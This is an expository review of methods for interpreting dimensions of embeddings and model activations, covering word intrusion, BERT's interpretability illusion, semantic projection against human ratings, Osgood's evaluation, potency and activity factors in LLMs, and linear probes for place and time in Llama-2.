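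Language models now sometimes take the place of the workers. In *SCDTour*, Aida and Bollegala (2025) used three small ones to judge embeddings trained on text from two historical periods. By this test, axes based on statistical independence were readable, while axes ordered by variance were not. With 100 variance-ordered axes, for example, the axis on which "chairman" scored highest in the earlier period had "globe", "self-satisfied" and "isaiah" among its top words. Aida and Bollegala's own method, which reorders and merges independent axes, gave "vote", "election" and "senator". When they merged everything into five axes, no method gave coherent words. But language models learn from the same kind of word statistics as the embeddings, so they might spot an intruder where a person would see no pattern.

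Word intrusion deals with hindsight bias and varying labels, but it covers only a handful of inputs at one end, so a topic can pass even if its next hundred words are unrelated. The test also can't show which label is right when several fit the same words. For example, "elephant", "whale", "giraffe", "rhinoceros" and "hippopotamus" could be labelled "large", "heavy" or "popular in children's books".

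### One direction, several names

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found a more serious problem when they looked for meaningful dimensions in BERT, Google's 2018 language model. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), they gave the model 624,712 sentences from four collections and took a 768-coordinate vector for each sentence from the last layer. They read the ten sentences with the highest values on one coordinate.

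With the model unchanged, the top sentences on coordinate 221 differed in theme across three datasets. On the question-and-answer site Quora, they were questions about the meaning of songs, such as "Mad World" by Tears for Fears, and someone who saw only these might label the coordinate "song titles". In a set of Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and reported events, such as an air battle in September 1940. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or pocket.

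To see how common this was, two annotators looked for a shared pattern in each list of ten sentences. They knew which collection a list came from, but not whether its sentences had high values or were a random sample.

| Lists of ten sentences | Number of lists | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest on one coordinate | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Highest along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
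| Chosen at random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Random lists rarely had these patterns, so the patterns were real in that sense. But random directions produced them as often as the model's own coordinates did, so finding a pattern is no evidence that a coordinate is special. The patterns also changed with the source of the sentences, and Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 different patterns per coordinate across the four collections.

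Someone who sorted British places by latitude and read the top of the list might label the dimension "islands", because the northernmost places in Britain are islands. Someone who did the same for Italy might label it "mountains", because the northernmost places there are Alpine villages. Both labels correctly describe the places at the top of the list, but neither describes latitude. Those places look like a coherent group because places close together tend to be alike.

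Bolukbasi and colleagues found both conditions for this illusion in BERT. The four collections occupy different regions of the space, so a linear classifier could tell most of them apart. Within each region, similar sentences lie close together, so the far end of any direction tends to reach a cluster of them. If clusters cause the patterns, the top sentences in a list with a pattern should lie about as close to each other as to their nearest neighbours in the full space. These two sets of distances overlapped more for lists with a pattern (0.026 on average) than for lists without one (0.010). Both numbers are small, so clustering may be only part of the explanation.

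The number of patterns found also depended partly on the annotator. One found 1.6 per list on average, and another found 0.56. A few unusual sentences also appeared in many lists. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten Quora sentences on 56 of the 768 coordinates, and the most isolated 1 per cent of Quora sentences filled 48 per cent of all top-ten places. But the illusion persisted without these sentences.

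BERT does have some directions whose meaning is more stable, and the researchers found them by looking at the whole range instead of the ends. For each coordinate, they divided the sentences into five equal groups, from lowest to highest, and counted how often a given word occurred in each. The five counts would rise or fall steadily by chance about 1.7 per cent of the time. In any single collection, between 23 and 30 per cent of the pairings of a word with a coordinate had such a trend. Only about 1.6 per cent rose in all four collections or fell in all four. This is far more than chance would produce across four collections, but fewer than one in ten of the trends found in one collection held in all of them. The words with the most trends were mainly common ones like "can", "is" and "was", which a person reading ten sentences would hardly notice.

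Researchers still name axes from a single collection. In *SEMASIA*, Pandolfo, Grimaldi and colleagues (2026) used UMAP to reduce the vectors of an image model to six axes, then described what each axis separated. Among the large carnivores in one set of photographs, one axis separated cats from dogs and bears, and another separated dogs from bears. These descriptions may be accurate for carnivores, but the BERT results are a reason to check what the same axes separate among vehicles or flowers before naming them. UMAP also bends the space, so its axes need not match any straight direction in the model.

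### Factors designed to be readable

One can also build a factorisation so that its numbers have a meaning from the start. *From latent factors to language* (Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues, 2025) does this with bounded simplex-structured matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of ratings as a product WH. Every entry of W must lie within the rating scale, here 1 to 5, and each viewer's column of H must contain non-negative numbers that add up to one.

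A column of W then looks like the ratings of an imaginary viewer, which Manderlier and colleagues call a user type, and each real viewer is a blend of types. If someone is 70 per cent a type that gives a film 5 stars and 30 per cent a type that gives it 2, the predicted rating is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.1. Readers don't have to guess what a value of −0.8 means. The constraints also remove most of the rotation ambiguity, but someone still has to read each column and name the type.

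Manderlier and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 for this job. The model received each type's predicted ratings for 100 films, with titles and genres, and wrote descriptions of five types: the Epic Enthusiast, the Thought Provoker, the Nostalgic Visionary, the Thrill Seeker and the Dark Explorer. They had told it to make the descriptions clearly different from each other, so the variety of the names is no evidence that the types differ much. The descriptions also overlap. The Epic Enthusiast wants "high-octane" experiences and the Thrill Seeker "high-energy" ones, while both the Thought Provoker and the Dark Explorer like dark films about human nature. The Nostalgic Visionary likes *Aladdin* and *Twelve Monkeys*, and the label that links them may partly reflect hindsight.

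Manderlier and colleagues also considered readability when choosing the number of types. The typical error on unseen ratings was 0.83 stars with three types, 0.85 with five and 0.89 with ten. They chose five as a compromise between accuracy and a useful number of distinct types.

They then tested explanations based on the model. Students and staff at a Belgian university each rated ten films, and the researchers added these ratings to training data from about 135,000 users of the film site MovieLens. Later, 326 of the participants, in four groups, each judged three recommended films. One group received no explanation. The other three read short explanations that the language model had written from the user types, from films the participant had liked, or from both. Participants rated their agreement, on five-point scales, with seven statements about whether the explanation was clear, useful,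 persuasive, trustworthy and satisfying.

The median answer was 4 out of 5 on every question in every group. Explanations made no detectable difference to how much people liked the recommended films (p = 0.64). People who read explanations based on films they had liked rated their understanding of why the film was recommended, and of how the system worked, higher than people who read explanations based on user types. The combined explanations scored lowest on satisfaction. All these differences were small or negligible. Still, the difference in understanding is a problem for anyone who wants to judge explanations by asking readers, because the system combines user types and doesn't compare films with a viewer's past favourites, so readers felt better informed by the less accurate explanation. In their comments, several readers of the type-based explanations complained that the text could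 apply to any film or any person.

This last complaint may be partly due to the instructions, which told the language model to describe broad trends and leave out how much weight each type had. The participants never judged the five type descriptions, so we can't tell from this study whether "Thrill Seeker" is a good name for its column. One could test that by showing people the description and two films it doesn't mention, and asking which film that type rates higher.

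## Comparing positions along a dimension with human ratings

Semantic projection avoids hindsight by starting with the attribute instead of a list of inputs. A researcher builds a direction for an attribute such as size from a few words that mean "large" and "small", then checks whether other words fall along it in the order people would put them in.

### From antonyms to a direction

The distance between two word vectors gives a single measure of how alike the words are. But as Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022) point out in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, people's judgements of similarity depend on the question. Dolphins and alligators are similar in size but not in how dangerous they are. A separate direction for each attribute allows for this. The recipe has four steps:

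1. Choose three words for each end of the scale, such as "large", "big" and "huge", and "small", "little" and "tiny".
2. Subtract each "small" vector from each "large" vector and average the nine differences.
3. Project the vector of each animal onto this average direction.
4. Compare the projections with people's average ratings of the animals' size.

The subtraction matters because a word's vector stores more than its position on one scale. Suppose a vector's first coordinate records how common the word is in everyday talk and its second records size, with "large" at (4, 1), "small" at (4, −1), "elephant" at (1, 3) and "mouse" at (3, −2). The dot product with "large" alone is 7 for "elephant" and 10 for "mouse", which wrongly ranks the mouse as larger. Subtracting "small" from "large" cancels what the two words share and leaves (0, 2), whose dot product is 6 with "elephant" and −4 with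 "mouse".

Real embeddings behave similarly. Grand and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.47 between projections and ratings when they used both ends of each scale, but only 0.06 when they used one end. Using whichever end fitted the ratings better was still worse than using both.

Rotating the axes doesn't affect the method, because the vectors for the antonyms rotate along with those for the animals. But stretching the axes can change the correlation with ratings, as it changed Carrington and colleagues' similarity scores, even though the model's predictions stay the same.

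### Fifty-two comparisons with raters

Grand and colleagues used GloVe vectors with 300 coordinates, trained on about 42 billion tokens of web text. They used nine categories of items (animals, clothing, professions, weather, sports, mythological creatures, cities, US states and first names) and 17 attributes. Many of the 153 possible pairings of a category with an attribute make no sense, such as names with temperature, so they kept 56 that seemed suitable either to them or to a separate group of 50 people.

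For each pairing, 25 people placed every item (usually 50 in total) on a slider from 0 to 100. The ends of the slider were labeled with the words that defined the direction. In four pairings, including cities by temperature and clothing by size, the raters hardly agreed with one another. Grand and colleagues dropped these, which left 52.

They measured the fit in two ways. One was the ordinary correlation, which a few extreme items can inflate. The other was the share of item pairs that had the same order in the projection and the ratings, which is about 50 per cent for random guesses. To see how large either figure could be by chance, they shuffled the item labels 10,000 times and recomputed both figures each time. They also corrected for running 52 tests.

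| Items and attribute | Correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| First names by gender | 0.94 | 87% |
| Professions by gender | 0.92 | 84% |
| Weather by danger | 0.79 | 80% |
| Animals by size | 0.67 | 74% |
| Animals by danger | 0.60 | 70% |
| Animals by intelligence | 0.08 | 55% |
| Animals by weight | 0.07 | 51% |
| Cities by cost | −0.15 | 47% |

Both measures were significant for 32 of the 52 pairings. Gender and danger worked in all six categories where Grand and colleagues tested them. Intelligence worked for names, sports and professions but not for animals, cities or states.

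Large animals are usually heavy, so if the size direction works for animals, a weight direction should work almost as well. The weight direction may fail because words such as "heavy" and "light" have other common uses, as in "heavy metal" and "light blue", so the line between them doesn't track weight. In that case, the embedding might still contain a good direction for weight that these words don't identify. A poor match with human ratings is therefore weak evidence that the embedding lacks an attribute.

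### Agreement between raters as a ceiling

Raters disagree with one another, so even a perfect method couldn't match their average exactly. To estimate the highest correlation a method could reach, Grand and colleagues split the raters of each pairing into two halves and correlated the halves' average ratings. The median correlation between halves was 0.94. Dividing each pairing's correlation between positions and ratings by its estimated ceiling raised the median from 0.47 to 0.52.

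An earlier version of the study, *Semantic Projection* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2018), reported the same unadjusted median, but an adjusted figure of 0.61 and 31 significant pairings instead of 32. The adjusted figures differ because the 2018 version used a different ceiling, the correlation between each rater and the average of the others, which had a median of 0.76. That ceiling was too low, because the projections are compared with average ratings, which are much less noisy than one person's.

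Even 0.52 is slightly too high. Rater noise affects both halves of a split group but only one side of the comparison with projections, so the usual correction divides by the square root of the reliability. That would give about 0.48 for a pairing with median values. The raters agreed well enough that the adjustment makes little difference, and most of the gap between projections and ratings has some other cause.

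Extreme items might have produced some of the successes, since "huge" probably often occurs near "whale" and "tiny" near "mouse". When Grand and colleagues removed the ten most extreme items from each of the 32 successful pairings, the median correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47. The raters also agreed less about the remaining items, and a statistical test gave no evidence that projection had suffered more than the ratings. Projection therefore has some success with middling items too, though less than with the full set.

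The fit also varied with the embedding. With the same procedure, the median correlation was 0.42 for BERT, 0.41 for FastText, 0.33 for word2vec and 0.26 for ELMo, an early model whose word vectors depend on context.

### Choosing better endpoints

Each of the nine arrows behind a direction typically lay about 57 degrees from the average of the other eight. That is closer than the roughly 85 degrees between arrows for different attributes, but two reasonable pairs of antonyms can still give quite different directions. According to Cultural Cartography's tutorial *Juxtaposing "Anchor" Terms*, Boutyline and Johnston found that directions tend to be more accurate when their arrows are more nearly parallel, and that parallelism predicted accuracy better than other measures of reliability. Researchers can therefore use it to estimate how accurate a direction is likely to be without collecting ratings.

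Adjectives may also be the wrong endpoints. An ant is small for an animal but enormous next to an atom, as Iordan, Giallanza and colleagues (2019) note in *Context Matters*. They replaced the adjectives with objects from the category under test. For animals, the size direction ran from "rat", "rabbit" and "bird" to "elephant", "giraffe" and "lion". For vehicles, it ran from words such as "skateboard" and "scooter" to "spaceship" and "carrier". None of these objects was among the ten animals and ten vehicles that people rated. With embeddings trained on all of English Wikipedia, some of the correlations were as follows:

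| Attribute | Objects as endpoints | Adjectives as endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Size of animals | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Size of vehicles | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Cost of vehicles | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| Danger of animals | 0.52 | 0.68 |

Across all the embeddings, object endpoints matched human ratings best for 18 of 24 attributes and tied for best on five more. Training on a narrower set of texts often helped too. With object endpoints, embeddings trained on about 70 million words of nature articles raised the correlation for animal size to 0.93, although the full Wikipedia has nearly 30 times as much text.

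With only ten objects, though, each correlation is very uncertain. If we treat the animals as a random sample, a correlation of 0.60 is compatible with a true value from about −0.05 to 0.89. The overall pattern across 24 attributes is stronger evidence than any single correlation.

Using objects as endpoints also changes what the direction means. Someone who picks "rat" and "elephant" already knows how big those animals are, so the method uses a little labelled data. The direction from "rat" to "elephant" may also include other differences, such as whether the animal lives in cities. If this direction orders animals by size better than a small-to-large direction does, that is evidence for a dimension of animal size, but not for a general dimension of size that applies to both animals and vehicles.

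### Correcting a direction with ratings

A direction built from antonyms sometimes ranks things in an obviously wrong order. *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments* (Erk and Apidianaki, 2024) reports a test on 13 animals in which the GloVe size direction ranked the ant third largest, just below the whale and the mammoth. Erk and Apidianaki tried to correct such directions with some of the ratings that Grand and colleagues had collected, and kept the rest for testing.

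Erk and Apidianaki used the ratings alone to look for a direction along which the words' projections were a linear function of their ratings. They found a perfect fit every time, even after randomly reassigning the ratings to the wrong words, as one would expect with 300 axes and at most 50 words. On words left out of the fitting, these directions put 54 per cent of pairs in the right order, hardly better than guessing.

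They therefore used the antonyms to limit the search. If **w**ᵢ is the vector of word *i*, *y*ᵢ its rating and **d** the direction from the antonyms, they looked for the direction **f** that minimises

α Σ (**w**ᵢ·**f** − *c* *y*ᵢ − *b*)² + (1 − α)(1 − cos(**d**, **f**)).

The first part penalises wrong predictions of the ratings, with *c* and *b* converting ratings into positions along the direction. The second part penalises turning away from the antonym direction, and α sets the balance between them. The best version also treated the antonyms as extra words with ratings beyond either end of the scale. It raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 64 to 80 per cent. The gain averaged 27 percentage points for the fifth of pairings where antonyms alone had worked worst, but less than 2 points for the fifth where they had worked best.

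These gains are probably smaller than they look. To get more comparisons from a small test set, Erk and Apidianaki compared each left-out word with the training words as well as with other left-out words. Suppose a method places 40 training words perfectly and puts ten new words near the middle in random order. It will get about three quarters of the comparisons between new and training words right, and about 72 per cent of all comparisons involving new words, without any information about the new words. An antonym direction doesn't have this advantage, because it isn't fitted to any ratings.

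Measuring the errors in the predicted ratings avoids this problem. The ratings were standardised, so predicting the average for every word gives a mean squared error of about 1. The corrected directions did better than this with GloVe, with a typical error of 0.7, but worse with BERT and RoBERTa, with an error of about 2. Erk and Apidianaki also tested the method on ratings of the formality or complexity of more than 1,100 words, too many for a direction in 300 dimensions to fit perfectly. On these ratings, the version that did best on the other data did slightly worse with GloVe than antonyms alone. Ratings can therefore probably improve a poor direction, but the evidence is weaker than the jump from 64 to 80 per cent suggests.

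### Osgood's three factors

Rating words on scales between opposites is much older than word embeddings. In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood and colleagues asked people to place words on scales such as soft–hard, ugly–beautiful and slow–fast, a method known as the semantic differential. The scales overlapped heavily; for example, people tend to describe soft things as kind and strong things as big.

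Osgood and colleagues found that three factors accounted for much of the variation in people's ratings of words. They named them evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Later researchers found similar factors in many countries. Someone's ratings of a word on these three factors predict many of their other ratings of it fairly well.

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for the same structure in the token embeddings of Google's Gemma 3 models. They used a survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated words on many scales, with about 24 ratings per word on each scale. They removed words that the models split into several tokens, along with unsuitable scales, which left 301 words and 28 scales. They built a direction for each scale from ten pairs of antonyms. The correlations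 between the words' projections onto these directions and their human ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

Kozlowski and colleagues then repeated the test after whitening the embeddings, which stretches and shrinks the space until the tokens are equally spread out in every direction. The causal inner product is based on the same idea. Whitening lowered the average correlation with ratings by about 20 per cent. They conclude that the original overlaps between directions carry meaning. The correlation could instead have fallen because whitening enlarges directions in which tokens hardly differ and which hold mostly noise. Either way, the correlation depends on the choice of geometry as well as on the words.

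Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, tested whether hidden layers also match the ratings, using 360 words and 32 scales from the same survey. They gave each model four short prompts about each word, such as a request to define it, and averaged the activations over the tokens of each prompt and then over the prompts. The activations came from layer 8 of Llama 3.2 3B and layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B. The correlations with the ratings ranged from just above 0.3 to above 0.8 and were slightly higher in the smaller model. Two Qwen3 models gave similar results.

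### How much the scales overlap

Two scales can overlap in their scores, when words that score high on one also tend to score high on the other, or in their directions, when the angle between them is less than a right angle. The scores can be correlated even if the directions are at right angles. For example, scores for size and danger would still be correlated in a list that contained only mice and tigers.

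Kozlowski and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, many pairs had small overlaps, with values between 0.1 and 0.3. Pairs of scales with more similar directions also tended to be more strongly correlated in the survey, with a correlation of 0.76 between cosine similarity and survey correlation. This is hard to explain if the overlaps are only accidents of storing many features in a limited space.

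Kozlowski and colleagues looked for Osgood's factors by applying principal component analysis to both the survey and the projections. This method finds the mixtures of scales that account for the most variation. In the survey, the components resembled evaluation, potency and activity. In the Gemma models, the first component was clearly evaluation and the third was roughly activity. The second contrasted words like "plain" and "slow" with words like "spicy" and "fiery", which they described as closer to vibrancy than to potency. Together the three components accounted for 40 to 55 per cent of the variation across the 28 scales, compared with about 11 per cent if the scales had been unrelated and equally variable.

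In the hidden layers, Kozlowski and Boutyline analysed both the directions and the words' positions on them. Three components accounted for more than 45 per cent of the variation among the 32 directions in the small Llama model and more than 33 per cent in the large one. If all the directions were at right angles, three components would account for about 9 per cent.

Only the first component, evaluation (good versus bad), closely matched its counterpart in the survey. The second and third matched well only after canonical correlation analysis, which takes weighted combinations of the components on each side to make them correlate as strongly as possible. The two sets of three components therefore span similar subspaces, but their second and third axes differ. Because the method maximizes correlation and there were only 32 scales, some of the agreement would arise by chance.

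### Moving a word on one scale

Moving a word along one direction also moves it along any direction that overlaps with it. If the cosine similarity between the beautiful–ugly and soft–hard directions is 0.3, moving a word 3 units towards "beautiful" increases its projection towards "soft" by 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. This follows from the geometry alone, so it doesn't show whether the model's answers change as well.

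Kozlowski and colleagues asked Gemma models whether they associated a word such as "winter" more with "kind" or with "cruel". They then steered the model by adding a vector to the word's embedding that moved it towards "beautiful", and asked again. They did this for all 28 directions and measured how the probabilities of the answers changed on the other scales. The changes were roughly proportional to the cosine similarity between the steered direction and the measured one. In the smallest model, the probabilities shifted by about 10 percentage points on average for the most closely aligned pairs of directions. The effects were smaller in the larger models.

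The results in hidden layers were similar. Kozlowski and Boutyline shifted each word's vector by a third of its length, only at the positions where the word appeared in the prompt. They didn't change the final position, where the model produces its answer, so the intervention altered the representation of "piano" rather than just making the word "soft" more likely. Spillover again followed cosine similarity. It was much weaker in the 70-billion-parameter model, but the effect on the target scale was also weaker, by a factor of about ten. The weaker spillover therefore doesn't show that the larger model keeps its scales more separate.

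These experiments are better evidence than correlations that the model uses something in these directions, but they don't show that it uses a separate dimension for each scale. Suppose the model's answers depended only on whether a word is good or bad, and that each direction contained some of this general evaluation. Pushing a word towards "beautiful" would also push it towards "good", making the model more likely to call it kind. If two directions overlapped only through their shared evaluation, their cosine similarity would be the product of each one's similarity to the evaluation direction, so the spillover could still follow the cosine similarities. To separate the two explanations, one would have to remove the evaluation part from each direction and repeat the experiment with what remained.

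### Other explanations for a match

General evaluation can also produce a match with ratings. Suppose projections onto a danger direction have a correlation of 0.6 with danger ratings, and that both have a correlation of −0.8 with how good people think each thing is. The correlation that remains after taking goodness into account is

(0.6 − 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) = −0.04 / 0.36 ≈ −0.11.

The match would have arisen only because dangerous things are usually bad. These numbers are invented, but the problem could arise for scales like kind–cruel, because both the survey and the models have an evaluation component. It is less plausible for animal size, since large animals aren't obviously better or worse than small ones.

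Erk and Apidianaki found that sorting words by frequency put an average of 58 per cent of pairs in the right order for the attributes that Grand and colleagues had studied. GloVe directions built from antonyms did only slightly better, averaging 64 per cent, but their accuracy varied a lot between attributes. For names by gender, the antonym direction got 87 per cent of pairs right.

Zhu, Duan and Li (2026) controlled for several such explanations in *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?* They took posts from 28 Reddit communities, 17 of them about mental health, and averaged the embeddings of each community's posts. They tested whether communities lay close together when a symptom table showed that their conditions had similar symptoms. Some agreement would be likely even if the embeddings held no information about symptoms, because people in distress write in similar emotional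 tones. They therefore controlled for valence, arousal and dominance, which closely resemble Osgood's factors, and for writing style and topic. The distances still agreed substantially with the symptom table. The study measured distances between communities rather than positions along a single direction, but researchers can apply the same kind of control to semantic projection.

Even a match that survives such controls shows only that the embedding agrees with people's beliefs, which may be wrong. Grand and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 between ratings of first names by intelligence and the names' positions in the embedding. Names have no intelligence, so both the ratings and the embedding must reflect associations that people have with the names. Joseph and Morgan (2020) compared embeddings with surveys of beliefs about kinds of people on 17 dimensions. The match was close on average,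 but much better for gender than for race. An embedding that reproduces people's beliefs on one dimension may therefore misrepresent them on another.

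## Predicting known attributes with trained probes

Semantic projection depends on the words chosen for the two ends of a scale, and "heavy" and "light" were a poor choice for the weight of animals. A probe gets its direction from labelled examples instead. An algorithm takes the vectors and weights of many animals and finds the direction that best predicts weight, which the researcher then tests on other animals. If such a direction exists, a probe will usually find it. But because the probe learns, it can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with the model, and much of the research on probes is about ruling those reasons out.

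### Fitting and testing a probe

For a quantity such as weight or year of birth, a linear probe predicts **w**·**h** + *b*, where **h** is the input's vector, **w** has one weight for each axis and *b* is a constant. The usual method, ridge regression, chooses **w** and *b* to minimise

Σ (*y*ᵢ − **w**·**h**ᵢ − *b*)² + λ‖**w**‖²,

where *y*ᵢ is the true value for input *i*. The first part adds up the squared errors. The second penalises long weight vectors, and λ sets how strongly. The prediction is the input's projection onto the direction of **w**, rescaled and shifted, so a probe for one quantity always picks out one direction.

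The usual score is R², which is one minus the ratio of the sum of squared errors to the sum of squared deviations from the average. Perfect predictions give 1, predicting the average every time gives 0, and anything worse gives a negative score.

For categories, such as parts of speech, the probe has a weight vector and a constant for each category *k* and converts the scores into probabilities:

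p(*k* | **h**) = exp(**w**ₖ·**h** + *b*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(**w**ⱼ·**h** + *b*ⱼ).

Training minimises the cross-entropy, −Σ log p(*y*ᵢ | **h**ᵢ). An example adds 0.22 to this sum if the probe gives the right category a probability of 0.8, and 2.30 if it gives it 0.1. With two categories, the probabilities depend on the weight vectors only through their difference, which is again a single direction. A nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network, can also predict attributes whose values are not ordered along any single direction.

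As with semantic projection, rotating the axes makes no difference. Stretching them changes the penalty, and so can change the result.

A probe with thousands of weights can fit noise, just as Erk and Apidianaki's directions could fit randomly reassigned ratings, so it has to be scored on held-out examples. Near-duplicates across the training and held-out sets can spoil this test. For example, if half of a singer's songs are in the training set, a probe can predict the release dates of the other half by recognising the singer.

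Choosing a layer by its test score can also inflate the reported result, as when someone trains a probe on each of 80 layers and reports the best score. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, avoided this by splitting the training data again and using one part to choose the layer.

### Film genres from ratings

Selke and Balke used probes to test the claim that factors learned from film ratings have meanings. They took nearly 10 million ratings of 8,938 films from MovieLens and factorised them in several ways, with 10, 50 or 100 factors. They tried to predict each film's IMDb genres from its factors, using the 13 genres that each covered at least 5 per cent of the films. A film could have several genres.

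Their linear probe was a support vector machine, which looks for a flat boundary between, say, horror films and all others. Unlike the loss above, its loss penalises only films that lie on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. A second version, with a radial basis function, allows curved boundaries and can pick out clusters. For each genre, they trained the probes on a random 40 per cent of the films, tested them on another 10 per cent, and averaged the results of 20 such splits.

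Accuracy alone would have been misleading, because only about 5 per cent of the films are war films and always answering "not war" is right 95 per cent of the time. Selke and Balke therefore used a version of Cohen's kappa,

κ = (accuracy − majority accuracy) / (1 − majority accuracy),

where the majority accuracy is the score for always giving the more common answer. A κ of 0 means that the probe is no better than that, and 1 means that it makes no mistakes.

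With 100 factors from the standard regularised method, the average κ over the 13 genres was 0.20 for the linear probe and 0.25 for the curved one. With ten factors, the figures were 0.08 and 0.15. The curved probe's results varied greatly by genre:

| Genre | Share of films | κ from 100 factors | κ from distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horror | 10.1% | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Drama | 54.6% | 0.47 | 0.44 |
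| Comedy | 38.2% | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Action | 16.0% | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Science fiction | 8.6% | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Romance | 25.2% | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| War | 5.2% | 0.05 | 0.00 |

In terms of accuracy, horror and war would look almost the same, at roughly 95.6 and 95.1 per cent.

The last column comes from a baseline that uses no factor model. For each pair of films, Selke and Balke correlated the ratings of people who had rated both, and shrank the correlation towards zero if there were few such people. They converted the correlations into distances and placed the films in a 100-dimensional space that roughly preserved those distances. With the linear probe, the baseline's average κ was 0.19, against 0.20 for the factors, although Selke and Balke had expected the baseline to do much worse. The curved probe did better with the factors (0.25 against 0.17). People's ratings therefore contain information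 about genre, and both factorisation and this much simpler method preserve some of it.

Non-negative factors did worst, with a κ of 0.11 for the linear probe and 0.14 for the curved one. They held less information about the most obvious names, which is a drawback when non-negativity is used to make factors easier to name.

A low κ is weak evidence that the factors don't encode a genre. Suppose a probe gives every war film a 40 per cent chance of being a war film and every other film a 3 per cent chance. These scores separate the two groups perfectly, but they are all below 50 per cent, so the probe labels every film "not war" and κ is 0. The AUC is a better measure for rare categories. It is the chance that a randomly chosen war film gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-war film, which is 1 here and would be 0.5 for random guessing.

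### Predicting the factors from readable features

One can also run the prediction the other way. Datta, Kovaleva and colleagues (2017), in *Latent Factor Interpretations for Collaborative Filtering*, predicted each of a film's factors from features that people can read, such as its genres, director, keywords and plot devices. They then put the predicted factors back into the recommender. If **u** holds a viewer's factors, **a** the film's readable features and *f*ⱼ the predictor for factor *j*, the new rating is

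Σⱼ *u*ⱼ *f*ⱼ(**a**).

The result is a "shadow model" that makes recommendations from readable features alone. If its ratings are close to the original model's, the readable features account for most of what the factors do, even if no single factor has a name. Rotation ambiguity also matters less here than in naming factors, because with ordinary linear regression as the predictor, the shadow model's ratings are the same whichever axes the factorisation returns.

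Datta and colleagues used 20 million MovieLens ratings. Decision trees predicted better than linear models, especially when judged by the final ratings. A shadow model with dozens of trees is too complicated to read, so they measured each feature's influence instead. They replaced the feature with a value drawn at random from other films and checked how much the predicted rating changed. For one viewer, this might show that a recommendation of *Star Trek* came mainly from its genre and space-related keywords.

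To test whether such explanations were right, Datta and colleagues simulated viewers whose tastes they had chosen. With three types of viewer, the explanations scored 0.75 for agreement with the true tastes, 0.51 with partly randomised tastes and 0 with random ones. With ten types, the first two scores fell to 0.22 and 0.19, so the explanations hardly distinguished a viewer's real tastes from similar ones. When the researchers built the factors by hand to encode the tastes exactly, the method recovered the tastes perfectly. They therefore suggest that some of the errors come from the recommender, which may not have learned the tastes. They did not test the explanations on real people.

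### Places and dates in Llama-2

The best-known probes of language models predict place and time. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) asked whether models learn only superficial statistics or something closer to a model of the world. They gave Meta's Llama-2 models the names of places, people and works, and recorded the residual stream at each name's last token. They then trained ridge regression probes on these activations to predict latitude and longitude for places, and dates for people and works.

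The table gives R² on held-out names at 60 per cent of the models' depth. The nonlinear probe was a network with 256 hidden neurons.

| Names and target | 7B model, linear | 70B model, linear | 70B model, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide, coordinates | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Places in the US, coordinates | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Places in New York City, coordinates | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
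| Historical figures, year of death | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books, release date | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| News headlines, publication date | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The probes' scores rose steadily through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes scored barely higher than linear ones, which is good evidence that linear directions capture most of the information about place and time that probes can recover. Asking the model for the location before giving the name made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores.

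An R² of 0.91 leaves a typical error of 0.3 standard deviations, which is a large distance when the places are spread over the whole world. Someone who knew only which country each place was in could also do well by guessing the country's average coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark saw that a probe could do the same. If the model had a separate direction for "in France", "in Japan" and so on, the probe could predict latitude by adding these up, weighting each by the country's latitude. The map would then come from the coordinates used to train the probe, and the model would represent only which country each place is in.

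To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random guessing would give 50 per cent. For the largest model, this error rose from 7 to 16 per cent when the country was left out. The probe tended to put missing countries in the right direction from the others but in the wrong position. For missing centuries, the error hardly changed (11.5 against 11.9 per cent). They considered this weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates, since it could instead have directions for larger regions, such as continents.

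### How much the names give away

Some names reveal the answer. About a quarter of the places in Gurnee and Tegmark's worldwide data originally came with a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". They rewrote this as "Iowa's Dallas County", where attention can carry "Iowa" forward to the last token. Even without such hints, a name's words may occur mainly in texts about one region or period.

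Barenholtz replaced Llama-2's activations with static word vectors, which are the same in every context. Each name was represented by the average of the GloVe, word2vec or fastText vectors for its words. Probes trained on these averages, using the same places and people and the same training and test split, reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Llama-2's activations gave much better results, but the static vectors achieved more than half of Llama-2's R² for coordinates without any processing of context.

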